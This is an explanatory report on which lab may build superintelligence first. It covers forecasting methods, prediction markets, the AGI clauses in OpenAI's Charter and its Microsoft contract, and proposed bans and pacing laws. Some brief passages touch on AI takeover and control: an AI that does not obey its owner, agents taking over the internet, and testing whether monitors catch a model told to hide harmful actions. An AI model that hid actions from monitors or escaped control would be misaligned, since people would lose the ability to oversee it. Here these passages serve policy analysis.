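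In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Research involves both kinds of task, so AI may be excellent at making training code run faster but poor at deciding which line of research deserves a year's worth of chips.

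METR's evidence can't settle this because it also comes mostly from well-specified tasks. At a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the basis for the center's *When AI Builds AI*, experts had already failed to agree on how far the automation could go.

AI research now seems quite likely to accelerate to several times its old speed, because a modest speedup has probably happened already. A speedup of hundreds of times is much more speculative. It would require AI to take over nearly all the remaining human work without experiments becoming the bottleneck.

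### Would being first be decisive?

Bostrom's 2014 book gave the standard argument that a small lead might become a lasting one. He wrote that a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technology and other resources would let it dominate the world completely. Whether anyone gains one depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between competitors. The leader will probably finish a takeoff that lasts days before anyone else starts, while one that lasts decades will give rivals time to catch up. If the takeoff's length is somewhere in between, either outcome is possible. In the example with Labs A and B, a six-month lead is longer than a three-month takeoff but less than half as long as a 15-month one.

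The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did and did not take over the world. Bostrom attributes this to constraints on American leaders that a superintelligence might not face, such as divided authority, the cost of a war and doubts about winning it. He was thinking mainly of what the AI itself might do. A company that owned an obedient superintelligence would still be constrained by its board, by employees who might refuse orders, and by a government that could send in the police. If the AI did not obey, the company would have no advantage to use.

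A large software lead also doesn't immediately produce factories, weapons or medicines. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on capability, which would give rivals time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI that can accelerate research could fit a century of technological progress into a few years, and they list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers. Even if they are right, the leader would need to stay ahead long enough to turn ideas into equipment. Hacking is the clearest exception because it needs only software.

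The think tank RAND's 2026 strategy paper for the US government leaves open whether a lead in AI could become a decisive advantage. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 473* that this is one of five uncertainties on which RAND's choice of strategy depends. Acting alone may make sense if such an advantage is possible and the United States can keep it, but if the technology spreads too easily, no country can use AI to dictate terms to the rest.

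RAND therefore advises the government to keep its options open and to develop ways to track how advanced AI systems are at home and abroad. To judge whether a lead was decisive, a government would need to know the size of the capability gap, how many months it represented, and how quickly a rival could close it by stealing or copying.

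## How is the chance that a given lab is first estimated, and how far can it be trusted?

A lab with a three-month lead is more likely than its rivals to reach superintelligence first. How much more likely depends on the size of the lead, how uncertain each lab's arrival date is, and how much of that uncertainty the labs share.

### The calculation

Lab A is first at a particular moment if it arrives then and neither Lab B nor Lab C has arrived before. To get A's overall chance, a forecaster adds up the probability of this over every future moment:

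P(A is first) = ∫ f_A(t) × S_B(t) × S_C(t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

- t is the time from today, in years.
- f_A(t) is the probability density of A's arrival. Multiplied by a very short stretch of time, dt, it gives the chance that A arrives during that stretch.
- S_B(t) is the chance that B has still not arrived by time t, and S_C(t) is the same for C. Each further rival adds another factor of this kind.
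- The integral sign, ∫, means adding up over all values of t.

Multiplying the factors is correct only if the labs' arrival dates are independent.

The integral is easy if each lab has a constant rate of arrival, r, so that its prospects for the coming year are the same however long it has been trying. Then f_A(t) is r_A × e^(−r_A × t), S_B(t) is e^(−r_B × t), and the result is:

P(A is first) = r_A ÷ (r_A + r_B + r_C)

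If labs A, B and C have rates of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 a year, the total is 0.60, so A has a 50% chance of being first, B 33% and C 17%. A rate of 0.30 means a 26% chance of arriving within a year (1 − e^−0.30), and the chance that at least one of the three arrives within a year is 45%. Halving all three rates would double the expected wait but leave each lab's chance of being first unchanged, so in this model a forecaster could have a good idea which lab will build superintelligence first without knowing when it will arrive.

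Real labs get closer to superintelligence with time, so a forecaster may prefer to give each one an expected date. Suppose lab A's expected date is three months before lab B's, and each date has a standard deviation of 12 months. If the dates are independent and normally distributed, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 17 months (12 × √2), and A has only a 57% chance of beating B.

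### What the simple case leaves out

The dates are unlikely to be independent, because nobody knows how hard superintelligence is to build, and a discovery that makes it easier may help every lab. If the correlation between the two dates is 0.9, the standard deviation of the gap falls to 5.4 months and A's chance of being first rises to 71%, because surprises that move both dates together are less likely to put the rival ahead.

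The table returns to the constant rates and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | A | B | C | Another lab | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% | 17% | – | – |
| A pauses for the first year | 37% | 42% | 21% | – | – |
| B and C merge, and their rates add up | 50% | 50% together | | – | – |
| A new lab with a rate of 0.20 joins after two years | 46% | 31% | 15% | 8% | – |
| There is a 20% chance that no lab ever succeeds | 40% | 27% | 13% | – | 20% |

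If A alone paused for a year, it would go from the clear favorite to the second most likely winner. If all three labs paused for the same year, only the dates would change. Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* reports on a December 2026 panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group. The 19% is the estimated chance that deliberate pacing delays AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by at least a year. That chance matters less to which lab is first than whether the slowdown would bind every lab or only the cautious ones.

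Mergers are harder to model than they appear in the table. Two labs that pool their chips may do better than the sum of their rates, or they may spend a year deciding whose training code to use.

### Six possible latecomers

The new lab in the table has only an 8% chance of being first, even though it is as good as B, because there is a 70% chance that another lab reaches superintelligence before it starts. FutureSearch has made forecasts for six real newcomers, using their capital, compute and senior hires from the three biggest labs. A lab that releases models has a "frontier model" when it reaches the top five on a recognized index. For a lab that releases nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, FutureSearch relies on credible reporting and independent expert assessment. The table gives medians, with the 10th to 90th percentiles for the date.

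| Lab | Compute, end of 2028 | Capital raised, end of 2028 | Senior hires, August 2027 | First frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 0.29 GW | $12.5 billion | 3 | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 GW | $7.6 billion | 14 | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) |
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 GW | $8.8 billion | 6 | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) |
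| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 GW | $4.5 billion | 7 | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) |
| Discovery Loop | 0.21 GW | $6.5 billion | 12 | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) |
| AMI Labs | 0.028 GW | $2.6 billion | 2 | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) |

Even the inputs are very uncertain. Safe Superintelligence's compute is estimated at anywhere from 0.06 to 1.09 gigawatts, although Nvidia invested $5 billion in the company in July and gave it priority access to its next generation of chips. Thinking Machines is due to receive the most compute, but its first model, Inkling, ranked only 13th on the Artificial Analysis index at release.

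The late dates also mean different things for different labs. Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs are trying approaches that a leaderboard for language models may not measure, so either could make a major advance without improving its rank. FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop, which wants to automate research, to rely mostly on other companies' models.

Reaching the top five is also much easier than being first to superintelligence. FutureSearch forecasts about a 10% chance that Safe Superintelligence will have a frontier model by November 2027. If superintelligence arrived then, and each of the top five labs were equally likely to have built it, the company's chance of being first would be about 2%. For April 2031, the same calculation gives 10%. FutureSearch itself predicts that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before any of the six has "anything serious".

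That pair of favorites is fairly new. In April 2025, FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* described OpenAI as the leading contender. FutureSearch says that in January 2026 it picked Anthropic as the top lab of that year.

### What forecasting sites and markets say

Metaculus is a website where volunteers predict events and earn points for accuracy. Some of its questions are settled quickly. *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved to "No" after the year ended. But *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened in August 2025 and can stay open until the end of 2075.

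Metaculus forecasters favored Alphabet, Google's parent company, from the start and had hardly changed their minds by November. By then, traders in a similar market, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, preferred OpenAI. That market is on Manifold, a site where people bet play money.

| Forecast | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, August 2025 | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% |
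| Metaculus, November 2025 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% |
| Manifold, November 2025 | 24% | 29% | 12% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% |

Anthropic's rise to second place on Metaculus fits its 2026 sales and test results. Alphabet's lasting lead is harder to explain, since Google's models did not top the main rankings. Forecasters may be thinking of a distant date, when Google's money and in-house chips could matter more than this year's scores. Under the constant-rate model, the June figures imply that Alphabet's rate of arrival is only 1.25 times Anthropic's.

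These forecasts come from small groups. Metaculus had 61 forecasters on the question in 2025 and 78 in June 2026, and one Manifold trader commented, "This deserves more liquidity." The Information reported that Google DeepMind was the favorite in two other Manifold markets, so OpenAI's lead in this one may just reflect a few people's bets.

The largest real-money sites, Kalshi and Polymarket, attract far more money, but mostly for events that are expected soon and easy to check. The Information reported that bets on a single OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. Bettors on those sites put the chance that OpenAI would *announce* AGI in the following year at 11% to 15%. That is different from the chance that OpenAI would have AGI, since a company could announce it falsely or keep it secret.

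### When experts expect it

If superintelligence arrives soon, one of today's leaders will almost certainly build it, so the estimated date affects each lab's chance of being first. A forecaster might give Lab A a 60% chance of being first if superintelligence arrives before 2029 and 35% if it arrives later. If the chance of arrival before 2029 is 40%, A's overall chance is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 35% = 45%. Changing that 40% to 70% would raise A's overall chance to 52.5%, even with no new evidence about A.

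In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, many people moved their predicted dates earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also give a 35% to 65% chance of AI that outdoes top experts at virtually everything before 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. Some experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027 (Croxton, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026), and Dwarkesh Patel now expects it by 2030 (Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There’s No Time*, 2026).

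Lifland and colleagues' dates have moved back and forth. In December 2025, their group, the AI Futures Project, forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even his version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November, which is what METR's central estimates imply, so either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimates are too high.

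Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research is speeding up but denies that superintelligence must soon follow. METR's evidence covers only the automation of AI research, while people who expect a long wait usually think the obstacle comes later, for instance in collecting data about work outside AI labs. Lifland and colleagues' model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is superhuman at everything as one more research problem. If Tadepalli is right, today's leading labs could automate their research and still be years from superintelligence, which would give latecomers a better chance.

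Larger groups of experts have been much more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what lab leaders were warning about. About half of the variation in the answers came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

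The panel's best-known number, 23%, came from a survey asking experts what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of progress. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported it as the chance experts gave to "rapid progress" by 2030. But an expert could answer 23% while being certain that most panelists would not choose "rapid". The institute later corrected the wording in its report.

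Lab leaders give the earliest dates. Gizmodo reports that Dario Amodei predicted AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and that Elon Musk predicted it would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Anthropic seems to be the only AI company with an official date, and explains why its author is skeptical. These leaders see models that outsiders can't, but an early date also helps them attract the investors and staff they need.

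### How earlier forecasts fared

Some early AI researchers were far too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's claim in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and Marvin Minsky's in 1970 that machines with average human intelligence were three to eight years away. The archive leaves out correct predictions, so it can't show how common such errors were.

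Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake, predicting progress too late. In 2022, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) said 2035. A Google system did it in July 2025, according to Gizmodo. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). An AI-assisted proof settled one of the prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

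Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group to predict slightly too much progress. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. AI 2027 was also among the better forecasts, since events moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario. But 18 months is a short test, and someone who always predicts fast progress will look good during any period when progress is fast. Forecasters have also overestimated progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecast for the top score on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified was 88%, but the best model reached 81%.

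Katja Grace's 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers are a reason not to trust any group of forecasters after only one good result. Alexander graded both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). The 352 experts surveyed in 2016 had done very well on the milestones that could be checked, with six dates too early and six too late. The 2022 group set nine dates too late and none too early. ChatGPT came out three months after that survey and met five milestones that the experts had put four to ten years away.

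Forecasts also depended heavily on wording. In 2016, the median date was 2061 for machines that do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The order in which the 2022 experts expected AI to master tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. This finding is the most relevant to a race, because if specialists can't tell which abilities come first, they will struggle to tell which lab benefits.

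Crowds do better on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Events mostly happened about as often as forecasters had predicted, though forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, in which Metaculus forecasts beat a simple rule based on past frequency by 1.25 points for all questions and 0.88 for AI questions. Neither analysis tests a question like "Which lab will be first?", which can resolve only once.

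### Why a market can name the wrong winner

Nearly all these forecasts about labs concern AGI rather than superintelligence. In mid-2026, the Metaculus forecast for the time from "weak" AGI to superintelligence was 28 months, with a range from 8 to 117. If the leading lab took 28 months, a rival that reached AGI three months later would need to work only about 12% faster to reach superintelligence at the same time.

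Secret models are a worse problem. Under Manifold's rules, the winner is the lab that achieves human-level AGI and is first to reveal it publicly. If Lab A achieved it in March and kept its model internal, while Lab B achieved it in June and published in July, B would win the market. The price therefore depends partly on which lab is likely to announce its result. The same rules also say that if no lab has succeeded by 2030, the one with the most progress wins, so part of OpenAI's 29% is the chance that no lab succeeds by then and OpenAI has come closest.

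Long waits discourage people from correcting a bad price. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if Lab A is first, the price is 15 cents, and a careful forecaster thinks the true chance is 20%. Buying at 15 cents for an expected 20 cents gives her an expected return of only 2.9% a year, less than many savings accounts pay. Unless the site pays interest on the stake, she has little reason to buy. Anyone who expects superintelligence to make money worthless has even less reason to.

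Lab employees know about the secret models, so their bets could make the market price more accurate, but The Information reports that companies are trying to stop staff from betting on confidential information. Insiders may also have the most to gain from a misleading price, so the possibility that they are trading is not necessarily a reason to trust the market more.

The lab favored to be first can change with the threshold. In 2026, Alphabet was the favorite on Metaculus to reach AGI first, while Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* had OpenAI at 32%, Anthropic at 26% and Google at 23%. The Manifold market had 22 traders, so it is weak evidence about the labs, but the difference makes sense because a lab can work specifically on a set of puzzles.

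The formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose Lab A trains mainly on code and Lab B on a wider range of work.

| Threshold | A's rate | B's rate | A's chance of being first | B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% | 33% |
| Exceeding people at virtually all tasks | 0.10 | 0.20 | 33% | 67% |

These odds assume that reaching the first threshold doesn't help a lab reach the second. If automated researchers raised A's second rate to 0.40 while B's stayed at 0.20, A would from then on be the 67% favorite to reach superintelligence first, too. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagree about this step, so they could agree on the facts about two labs and still expect different ones to get there first.

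## Which promises, contracts and laws depend on the answer, and who decides?

In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing if a safety-conscious project was about to build AGI first. Its early agreements gave Microsoft rights that would end once OpenAI built AGI. Campaigners and some lawmakers now want to ban superintelligence, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed limits on AI progress. Somebody has to decide that AI has reached the relevant threshold, or is about to, before any of these commitments can take effect, and most of the documents don't say who.

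### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would vary, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

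OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later described this promise and the cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues that OpenAI must keep to its founding purpose, quotes Brockman as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

The Charter doesn't name anyone to estimate the chance of success, so OpenAI would have to do it by default. A high estimate would oblige the company to give up the race on which it plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

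The trigger is also ambiguous because "success" could mean building AGI at all or building it first. Suppose OpenAI and a rival each have a constant arrival rate of 0.5 a year, as in the previous section's probability calculation. Each then has a 63% chance of building AGI within two years, but only a 43% chance of building it within two years and before the other. The rival would therefore meet the trigger under the first meaning but not the second.

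Some forecasts suggest that, on the looser reading, the trigger has already been met. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI by early 2027 at the latest. Anyone who believed that and considered Anthropic safety-conscious should have concluded that OpenAI's promise applied. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance that some lab will build AI that outdoes top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The Charter sets a lower bar and a later deadline. Its AGI only has to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and its two years would now run until December 2028. On their view, then, the odds that somebody succeeds are probably better than even. The larger expert panels expect much slower progress and would probably disagree.

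It is unclear whether the promise still stands. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles* without repeating the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman's document does not mention the Charter, so he may have dropped the promise or merely left it out. He wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but did not explain the omission there. He also expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, which is a much weaker commitment than stepping aside.

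Euronews also quotes a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. This is a reasonable argument against OpenAI's old promise to help the leading lab, because that help would make the lab even more powerful.

Six months later, in October, Altman told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026) describes one as a merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and another as the first company to build self-improving AI using the profits to melt everyone else's chips. A merger would end the race, which was the Charter's aim, without anyone having to estimate which lab was closest.

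### The clause in Microsoft's contract

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows what happened to this condition over the seven years after the investment.

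Siegler's *The Endless Rebranding of AI* quotes Wired's description of the early terms between OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's board first had to determine that a model met the Charter's definition of AGI, and Microsoft could object only by suing. The board then had to determine that the model was "sufficient AGI", meaning that it could generate enough profit to pay OpenAI's investors the roughly $100 billion they were due. OpenAI had to provide evidence that the model would generate this profit, but didn't have to earn it first. Microsoft had to agree to this second determination, but could not unreasonably refuse.

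The $100 billion profit threshold depended on a forecast, even though a dollar figure looks more objective than "most economically valuable work". In August 2026, OpenAI's sales were running at a little over $40 billion a year. At an assumed profit margin of 25%, OpenAI would need about ten years to make $100 billion if sales didn't grow, and less than three if they tripled every year. Two accountants who agreed on what a model could do could therefore still disagree about whether it was "sufficient AGI", because they expected different sales growth.

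The two companies' interests also conflicted, because OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft would gain from delay. Altman admitted to Wired in 2023 that the vague standard gave OpenAI's board "a lot of control".

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration that it had reached AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* points out that OpenAI could no longer decide this alone. The announcement described the panel's task in one sentence and did not say who would choose the experts or what evidence they would see.

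The new terms also made a declaration of AGI less important. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

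The panel may never be needed. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's license would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. He is probably right about the payments, but the announcement doesn't mention the panel or the research methods, so the contract may still include part of the old arrangement.

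Few parties have had a stronger reason to make a definition of AGI work than Microsoft and OpenAI, which had billions of dollars at stake and could afford excellent lawyers. After trying a board, a profit test and a panel, they settled on calendar dates.

### The call for a ban and a draft treaty

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a ban on developing such AI until the public strongly supports the work and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep the AI under control.

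The Statement is an appeal, so it doesn't need the precision of a law. A law based on it would have to apply before the forbidden system existed, and officials couldn't use a definition of the finished system to decide which training runs to stop. If they relied on what labs say they are building, Anthropic might escape a ban that caught Meta Superintelligence Labs, because Anthropic mostly writes about "powerful AI".

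The conditions for lifting the ban are just as hard to apply. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at all tasks. An official could repeat the survey every year, but someone would have to decide how low that share must fall to count as a consensus.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, show what a workable prohibition might look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but nobody would have to recognize such a system to enforce their rules. The draft instead limits the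 number of calculations a developer may use to train a model:

- Developers could not train a model with more than 10^24 calculations.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would need approval, and officials would monitor the training.
- Below 10^22, they could do as they liked.

To prevent secret training, the agreement would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. If each chip does 500 trillion useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. A small company could therefore break the monitoring rule with 16 chips, but it would struggle to reach the forbidden range without a much larger and more visible cluster.

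An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could change the thresholds. Scher and colleagues consider both countries necessary because they think an American pause alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. In 2025 they believed the plan would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

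The plan would be far more disruptive now. GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 940 septillion calculations, about 940 times the upper threshold. Even DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models, but every frontier lab would have to stop training new ones at anything like the present scale.

### Bills before Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer describes in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

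Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

As Transformer describes them, these bills would make officials judge whether a model is advanced or dangerous, which is easier than judging whether it is a superintelligence. How much the bills cover would depend on how Congress defines an "advanced" model. Requiring approval at release would not stop a lab from using its best model internally to build the next one. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it today, they would apply from mid-2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI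 researcher.

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence, but if it became law, the first prosecution would probably depend on how a court interpreted the words "a broad range".

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes their two principles: limits should loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

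The proposal would measure progress by how well models predict text, along with other evaluations, but it gives no number for the first limit. It also doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. A lab could test this without defining superintelligence. For example, it could tell a model to hide harmful actions in 200 tasks and count how many the lab's monitors catch. But the lab would still need a pass mark, and a model might hide harmful actions better in real work than in a test.

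Downes has a stronger case against the idea that limits should rise with human abilities. If those abilities include what people can do with AI tools, each new model makes people more capable and so justifies a higher limit for the next one.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the essay's authors also argue for a limit on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond people's control if it is vastly beyond their understanding. Faisal contrasts the essay, which proposes no role for government, with the much more detailed plan Dario Amodei had published a few hours earlier.

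Amodei's plan began with a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet. He asked frontier labs to let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Under this plan, labs would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe.

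Competing labs that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, so they may need government help to do it legally. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Amodei asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. By then, OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

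*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic has begun applying a version of the speed limit to itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying the pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters, as cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Michael Parekh, 2026).

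Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude separate the takeoff of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

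The actual delay would be shorter still, because a lab can keep using its old model while it waits. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would triple it. During a 14-day wait, the lab makes 28 days of ordinary progress instead of 42. With the new model, it then makes up the missing 14 days of progress in less than five days. On the same assumptions, a 90-day wait would delay the lab by 30 days.

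In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks an international agreement is probably necessary because the United States is not that far ahead of China. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

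Another question is whether Amodei should have any say in the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and objects to giving its chief executive so much power. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the rules, but a weaker objection to the evaluators, who would give outsiders a better view of the company if they could publish their findings.

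### Three ways to draw the line

| Commitment | What triggers it | Who decides | Could anyone apply it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | A safety-conscious rival will probably build AGI within two years | Nobody named; in practice OpenAI | Only OpenAI, which may have dropped it |
| Microsoft agreement, October 2025 terms | OpenAI declares AGI | An independent panel | Probably not, since fixed dates have largely replaced it |
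| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Nobody named | No, it is an appeal |
| Draft international agreement | Training with more than 10^22 or 10^24 calculations | A council led by the United States and China | Yes technically, but no government has adopted it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Ultimately the courts | Only if Congress passes it |
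| OpenAI's proposed limits | Unspecified, but linked to whether people can monitor the model | Nobody named | No |
| Anthropic's waiting period | A new model advances the frontier | Anthropic | Yes |

A threshold can depend on a test of what a model can do, on something easier to measure, such as compute, or on a panel's judgement.

Capability tests are the closest measure of what people are worried about, but their results come late. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and if a law is meant to prevent superintelligence, a test that finds it shows that the law has failed. The best response is to test models during training and set the threshold well below the dangerous level. Scher and colleagues, for instance, want development to stop before AI can automate AI research. How much warning this gives depends on the speed of progress. If the threshold is five months below the danger point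 at the ordinary pace of research, officials have five months to act, but if research becomes ten times faster, they have about two weeks.

If a threshold is set in compute, an inspector can act before training begins and doesn't have to grade a model's answers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already uses such a threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. But better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute. If they keep cutting the compute needed threefold a year, a model trained just under the draft agreement's upper threshold could match GPT-6 Astra in a little over six years. At sixfold a year, it would take less than four.

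Scher and colleagues address this by letting their council lower the thresholds and by having the agreement restrict research into better algorithms. Lowering the thresholds is practical, but the research restrictions would be much harder to enforce, because a new algorithm can fit on a whiteboard and inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find it. Compute limits are therefore most useful for a delay of a few years, and become less reliable the longer they last.

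A panel can weigh evidence that no single number captures, such as whether a model shows good research judgement, but whoever appoints the members can influence the result. A well-tried solution from commercial arbitration is for each side to pick one member and for those two to pick a third. The companies could also appoint the panel and agree on its criteria years in advance, before either knows which answer it will want.

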